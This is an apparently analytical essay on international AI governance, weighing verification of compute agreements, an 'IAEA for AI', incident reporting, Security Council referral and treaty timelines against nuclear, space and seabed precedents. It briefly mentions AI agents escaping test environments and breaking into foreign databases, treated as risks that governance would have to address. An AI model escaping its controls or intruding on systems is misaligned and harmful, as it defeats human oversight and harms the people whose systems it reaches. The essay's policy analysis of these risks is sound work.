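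Harack and colleagues think states could already verify some other kinds of agreement, such as a commitment to pool resources for a shared project. States could also verify transfers of chips or knowledge, if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. The paper expects rules on AI in weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work, because armed forces would not want outsiders examining mobile devices used for sensitive purposes.

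If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a training run that once took 28,900 chips would take about 120 after five years. Harack and colleagues designed their system to allow for rapid progress and would extend it to small data centres, but it would probably arrive too late to contain today's capabilities and would have to concentrate on newer ones.

### Would rivals accept the inspections?

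Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect and developed mostly by private companies. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and replies that the differences can be instructive too, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the comparison, but it doesn't make AI easier to inspect.

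A more serious objection, from Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Inspectors need access to be confident that a rival is complying, but access can expose secrets, and restricting it leaves doubts. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them infer things they were never supposed to learn. Domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

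Governments have resisted intrusive verification before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States later rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might reveal proprietary information, as Wasil and colleagues recount. American AI companies have at least as many trade secrets to protect.

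Supporters of verification answer that modern cryptography can protect secrets during inspection. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. If the neutral data centre worked as planned, inspectors would learn little beyond whether a model had passed. This would greatly weaken Daley's objection, but a government would have to trust the system with its most valuable models before it had a long record of keeping secrets.

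Governments could also settle for less, as they did in 1963. Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which would give each side warning without limiting what the other could build. This would be easier to accept than a cap, but only if neither side expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead. Daley argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that thought it could win the race would have a strong reason to hide its progress.

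Panda likewise thinks that politics limited nuclear verification more than technology did, but recommends doing the technical work before governments want an agreement. Late in the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists tested monitoring methods together at the Nevada nuclear test site. IFP wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, already compare approaches that both countries might accept. They say the methods still need testing and the involvement of both governments, neither of which has agreed to let the other inspect a data centre.

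## Which features could a UN-anchored AI body borrow?

A UN-anchored AI body could now borrow incident reporting, a few narrow principles, and the IAEA's drafting method. Inspection, reserved seats, state responsibility for companies, and benefits in return for checks would work only if governments, especially those of the United States and China, changed their positions. International licensing and enforcement through the Security Council are unlikely.

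### The main proposals

The best-known proposal is an "IAEA for AI". Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, suggested it in 2021, and Sam Altman and António Guterres both supported the idea in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four models researchers have proposed: a scientific assessment body like the UN's climate panel, a standards and monitoring organisation like the IAEA, a programme for sharing access like the vaccine fund Gavi, and a joint safety project like the physics laboratory CERN. Of these, the UN has so far built only the scientific body.

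In July 2026, Chesterman returned to the idea of an agency, this time with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up their regulators. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies could start it without waiting for a universal treaty. The proposed agency is more like the IAEA of the late 1950s, which offered help and had almost nothing to inspect, than the IAEA of today.

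Other researchers have applied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of restraint for civilian technology to AI, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. In a 2024 version, computer chips replace nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of AI.

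Certification could also stand alone. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check that each national regulator enforced common standards, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed. Such an organisation would need far fewer inspectors than the IAEA, but national regulators would need reliable tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a 2024 statement by the British government's AI institute that tests could not yet certify a system as safe. MIRI's warning that AI is outpacing the tests suggests they still cannot.

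In May 2025, the General Assembly received its own proposals from an expert panel. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of all the Assembly's former presidents, convened the panel, according to David Wood's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired the panel, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

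The panel dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks. In *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), it asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly to consider an observatory to warn governments of advances, a certification system, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

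A framework convention sets out aims and procedures, and governments add detailed protocols later. The panel's version would sort AI by risk, with responses ranging from common standards and licences to joint research facilities for riskier systems, and would set red lines for development. The method has a mixed record. Governments agreed on an ozone convention in 1985 and in 1987 added the Montreal Protocol, which was in force by 1989. They agreed on a climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol did not enter into force until 2005 and never bound the United States.

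A special session would be easy to call, since Article 20 of the UN Charter requires only a majority of members. But it could only make recommendations, and the members have not called one. A May 2026 briefing for the same Council, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), still listed a request for a session as an item for discussion.

### Why many experts doubt an agency

Chesterman is also a sharp critic of the nuclear comparison. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he points out that nuclear energy depends on a defined set of techniques and specific materials, while "AI" covers a vast range of uses that are hard to contain. Governments also showed no interest in creating an agency in 2024. The Global Digital Compact did not mention one and asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office that would draw on existing resources.

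The UN is also badly suited to dealing with companies. The Assembly's first AI resolution only "encourages" companies to obey the law. Chesterman argues the biggest difference from the 1950s is that AI has produced nothing comparable to Hiroshima. The people who want AI controlled have little power over it, and the companies with that power would lose profits by restraining themselves.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations and the UN followed world wars, and the IAEA followed the atomic bombings. The essay accepts that governments acted swiftly in adopting the Montreal Protocol, but contrasts this with climate change, on which they have been slow to act despite fairly clear scientific agreement. AI moves faster than climate change, and governments don't agree on what the problem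 is.

The history of the three regimes supports this only in part. Governments discussed a plan while the shock of Hiroshima was fresh, but it failed, and the IAEA began twelve years after the bombing. Sputnik alarmed Americans but harmed nobody, and the seabed talks began with a speech about minerals. A crisis may help most when an institution already exists to respond to it. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments used the IAEA to negotiate a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force six months after the disaster. That supports Chesterman and Hall's case for building an agency before the first AI crisis, even if Chesterman is right that governments seldom do so.

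Another objection is that inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). An "IAEA for AI" could therefore copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. Counting chips is a partial answer, but the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, also considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, opposed global control of AI in an interview with RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026).

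An older criticism is that one agency would have too much to do. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay apparently from 2023, Nabil argued that autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development need different rules, and that existing UN bodies should handle them through voluntary frameworks. Governments have mostly followed that course. It has avoided some fights but left the UN with no body that can require a company to report anything about its most advanced models.

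### Nine features judged

This table judges each feature by the condition under which it worked in the earlier regimes:

| Feature | Condition for success | Does it hold in December 2026? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principles | The governments it would restrain agree on what it means | On a few narrow points | Usable now, if narrow |
| Small drafting group, later opened to all | The drafters want a text and control something others need | Partly | Usable now for voluntary rules |
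| Reserved seats for leading powers | Those powers already want the institution | Not in the American case | Usable if the United States decides to take part |
| Benefits for states that accept checks | Suppliers attach conditions to something scarce | Chips are scarce, but no common conditions exist | Usable if the chip suppliers agree |
| State responsibility for companies | Home governments accept it | No | Usable if they do |
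| Incident reporting | Reports cost little and reveal few secrets | Mostly | Usable now |
| Inspection by an agency | Inspectors have something to measure and permission to enter | Neither | Usable if both change |
| Referral to the Security Council | No permanent member protects the violator | No | Unlikely |
| International licensing or revenue sharing | Leading powers accept outside control over their companies' income | No | Unlikely |

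**Declaration of principles.** The 1963 space declaration worked because both superpowers already agreed on most of it. The Assembly could pass a broad declaration on AI without the United States, but the declaration would have little influence on American companies. A statement that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons has better prospects. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in November 2024, and Guterres repeated it to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Assembly would have to take up this statement separately, because its new AI bodies cover only non-military uses.

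Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is another candidate, since a treaty already bans the weapons themselves. Neither principle would require a company to slow down, so both are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. A principle about losing control of AI would be much harder to agree on. Glenn quotes Bengio as saying that the UN's scientific panel had no working group on AGI and that many members were more worried about present harms. Some resisted discussing loss of control at all. The panel's September brief on escaped AI agents may mean this is changing.

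**Small drafting group.** The eight governments that first drafted the IAEA Statute could have run a useful agency by themselves. Chesterman and Hall would start an AI body with countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, without waiting for the United States and China. But the starting countries have few of the leading AI developers, so they look like the states that ratified the seabed convention in the 1980s and then had to compromise.

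But they have some things the leading developers need. Belgium and Portugal helped draft the IAEA Statute because they had uranium, and Japan and South Korea now supply materials and memory for AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies. Most of these governments, however, are American allies and may not want to use that power against the United States. For now, a group like this could write voluntary standards for testing and reporting, starting from the network of government AI institutes that already works on shared methods of measurement. Binding limits on advanced AI would need at least one of the two leading powers to help draft them.

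**Reserved seats.** An AI body could copy the formula for the IAEA's Board almost word for word, giving seats to the most advanced states without naming them. The United States and China would qualify by almost any measure, and regional seats would bring in countries that earlier AI groups left out. But a reserved seat will not attract a government that objects to the institution itself. The United States has left its reserved seat at the Seabed Authority unclaimed since 1998, and it now rejects global governance of AI outright.

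**An AI body could offer benefits to states that accept checks.** The United States attached inspections to the reactors and fuel it exported, and the IAEA later took over many of them. The equivalent for AI would be computing power, since anyone can download an open model without conditions. Participants at the November 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados discussed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They did not propose tying access to safety checks, but whoever paid for the pools could require them.

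*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise takes the IAEA's combination of inspection and technical help as a model. Applying this model on a large scale would require the United States to sell chips on internationally agreed terms, but it prefers to choose its own customers. A group of suppliers that withholds chips could also deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a risk that Hatz finds in several proposals of this kind. The benefits would mainly attract states that do not build the most advanced models.

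**Incident reporting** is the easiest feature to borrow because a state can report an accident without letting anyone into its data centres. Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The United States and China already have a channel for incidents, and the signatories of the Paris Call have promised to share alerts. *Advancing a Global Framework* cites the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which states have a legal duty to report certain outbreaks. A body could begin with voluntary reports and make them compulsory later.

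The UN's register of spacecraft has a loose deadline and vague entries. An AI agreement should avoid both problems by listing the kinds of incident that must be reported, such as a model escaping its test environment, and setting a deadline in days. Companies would report to their own government, which would pass the reports on to the UN. The UN still couldn't tell whether a company had hidden an incident, but if the incident later came to light, the missed deadline would be a clear breach.

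**Inspection by an agency.** Harack and colleagues think inspection needs five years of preparation, and even then the United States and China would have to agree to let inspectors in. The drafters of an AI statute could still copy Thailand's clause in the IAEA Statute, which lets any state volunteer for inspection and proved useful years later. A similar clause would require nothing of governments now, and they would not have to amend the statute if they wanted inspection later.

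**Referral to the Security Council.** Referring Iran to the Security Council led to sanctions only while no permanent member protected it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a veto can protect themselves and their allies. This is an even bigger problem for AI, because the United States and China have the most advanced developers and could each veto sanctions against itself. Referral might still embarrass a government, but a body that relied on it for enforcement could not enforce its rules against either country.

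**Licensing and revenue sharing.** Governments spent years fighting over how to share revenue from seabed mining, which has never produced any. A demand to share AI revenue would meet stronger resistance because AI companies already earn large sums. A licensing body would also have to decide which models companies could release, and the United States opposes far weaker international controls. Some researchers go further and suggest that only a joint international laboratory should build models above a certain size. That resembles the 1946 plan for an authority to run the most dangerous nuclear plants, and it would probably fail for the same reasons.

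### The leading developers are companies

A treaty binds states, but a few companies decide what the most advanced models can do and when to release them. Chesterman treats this as the central difficulty, since governments and companies hold different kinds of power over AI and have little reason to use it for a common purpose. Guterres told the Security Council that companies must also be accountable, as they are in aviation and medicine, but neither the Council nor the General Assembly has direct authority over them.

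All three regimes apply to private companies through states, whether the companies run nuclear plants, launch satellites or explore the seabed. An AI treaty could likewise require each government to license and supervise its leading developers.

Governments can control large technology companies when they are willing to accept the economic losses. Chesterman (2025) describes how China broke up some of its own between 2020 and 2023, which wiped trillions of dollars off their value. The United States decides which customers abroad may buy American companies' best chips. The main obstacle is therefore that governments do not want to restrain companies they regard as national assets. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that some executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta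 want to press ahead.

State responsibility would still be harder to apply to AI than to space. A rocket launch is easy to see, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign database may be hard to trace. Chesterman (2026) suggests requiring, at a minimum, that every AI system's actions be traceable to a person, company or state. Responsibility is even harder to assign for open models, because the developer may be in China, the user in Brazil and the computer in Ireland.

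Companies can also look for a more lenient government. The Metals Company turned to the United States when the Seabed Authority did not finish its mining rules, and an AI developer could move its training to data centres in another country. The Liability Convention suggests a partial remedy, since it can make several countries responsible for one launch. An AI treaty could likewise make both the developer's home country and the country hosting the data centre responsible, so that a company could not avoid oversight by moving only its headquarters or only its training.

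### Exempting the leading powers would exempt the main source of risk

The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought in the nuclear powers by leaving their weapons programmes alone. This made some sense for nuclear weapons, because one aim was to stop more countries from getting them, but it would make much less sense for AI. If the greatest danger comes from the most advanced models, most of it currently comes from developers in the United States and China. An agency that exempted those two countries would be left inspecting countries with few advanced models.

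No redesign of the exemption fully answers this objection. Governments could exempt military programmes and apply the rules only to commercial developers, much as the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. But a company can sell the same model to a business and an army, so a military exemption could leave nearly everything outside the rules.

Part of the risk comes from other countries. As training gets cheaper, more governments and companies will be able to build what only the leaders can build today. A bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty might slow this spread, but it would do nothing about an accident at a leading developer. China might also reject such a bargain if it froze an American lead, much as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. One study that Hatz reviews argues that the Soviet Union did so because the plan seemed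 designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

The Outer Space Treaty is a better model here because its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit applies equally to every party. States accepted the ban because it required little of them. For AI, a modest incident-reporting duty that covered American and Chinese developers would address more of the danger than strict inspections that exempted them. Drafters should prefer weak rules for everyone to strong rules with an exemption, and tighten the weak rules later if they can.

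### How long would it take?

Guterres made his call for a framework within a year on 23 November 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. If governments moved at the pace of the earlier regimes from that day, binding rules would enter into force on these dates:

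| Precedent | Counted from | Until | Time taken | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, 8 December 1953 | 29 July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | July 2030 |
| Outer Space Treaty | The Assembly's first space committee, 13 December 1958 | 10 October 1967 | 8 years 10 months | September 2035 |
| Seabed regime | Malta's proposal, 1 November 1967 | 16 November 1994 | 27 years | December 2053 |

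This exercise is an illustration, not a forecast, because three cases can't establish a normal pace and the dates depend on where the count starts. For example, counting the space treaty from Eisenhower's proposal of September 1960 gives an equivalent date of December 2033. The exercise also assumes that the leading powers eventually want an agreement.

Several things could shorten the process. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted full drafts of the space treaty in June 1966, and it was in force less than 16 months later. If the United States and China had presented similar drafts on the day Guterres spoke, a treaty moving at the same pace would enter into force in March 2028. Governments can also require few ratifications for a treaty to enter into force, as they did for space, or apply it provisionally before then. They provisionally applied the seabed agreement from November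 1994, some twenty months before it entered into force.

The 1986 nuclear accident convention entered into force faster than any of them. At that pace, an AI agreement would be in force by May 2027, well within Guterres's deadline. But the convention required only prompt notification, it followed a disaster, and an agency was ready to run it. A voluntary reporting framework could also meet the deadline, because it would need no ratification.

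Even the IAEA's pace would be slow for AI. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a training run that takes 28,900 chips today would take about 530 by July 2030. A treaty that fixed a computing threshold in its text could be out of date before it entered into force. Some of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would therefore revise the threshold every year, and one pair of researchers suggested revising it every couple of months.

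Governments could put such numbers in an annex that the parties can change without a new round of ratifications. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote by special majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party. The United States accepted that rule for ozone in the 1980s, although it had objected a few years earlier to letting three-quarters of the parties rewrite the seabed mining system.
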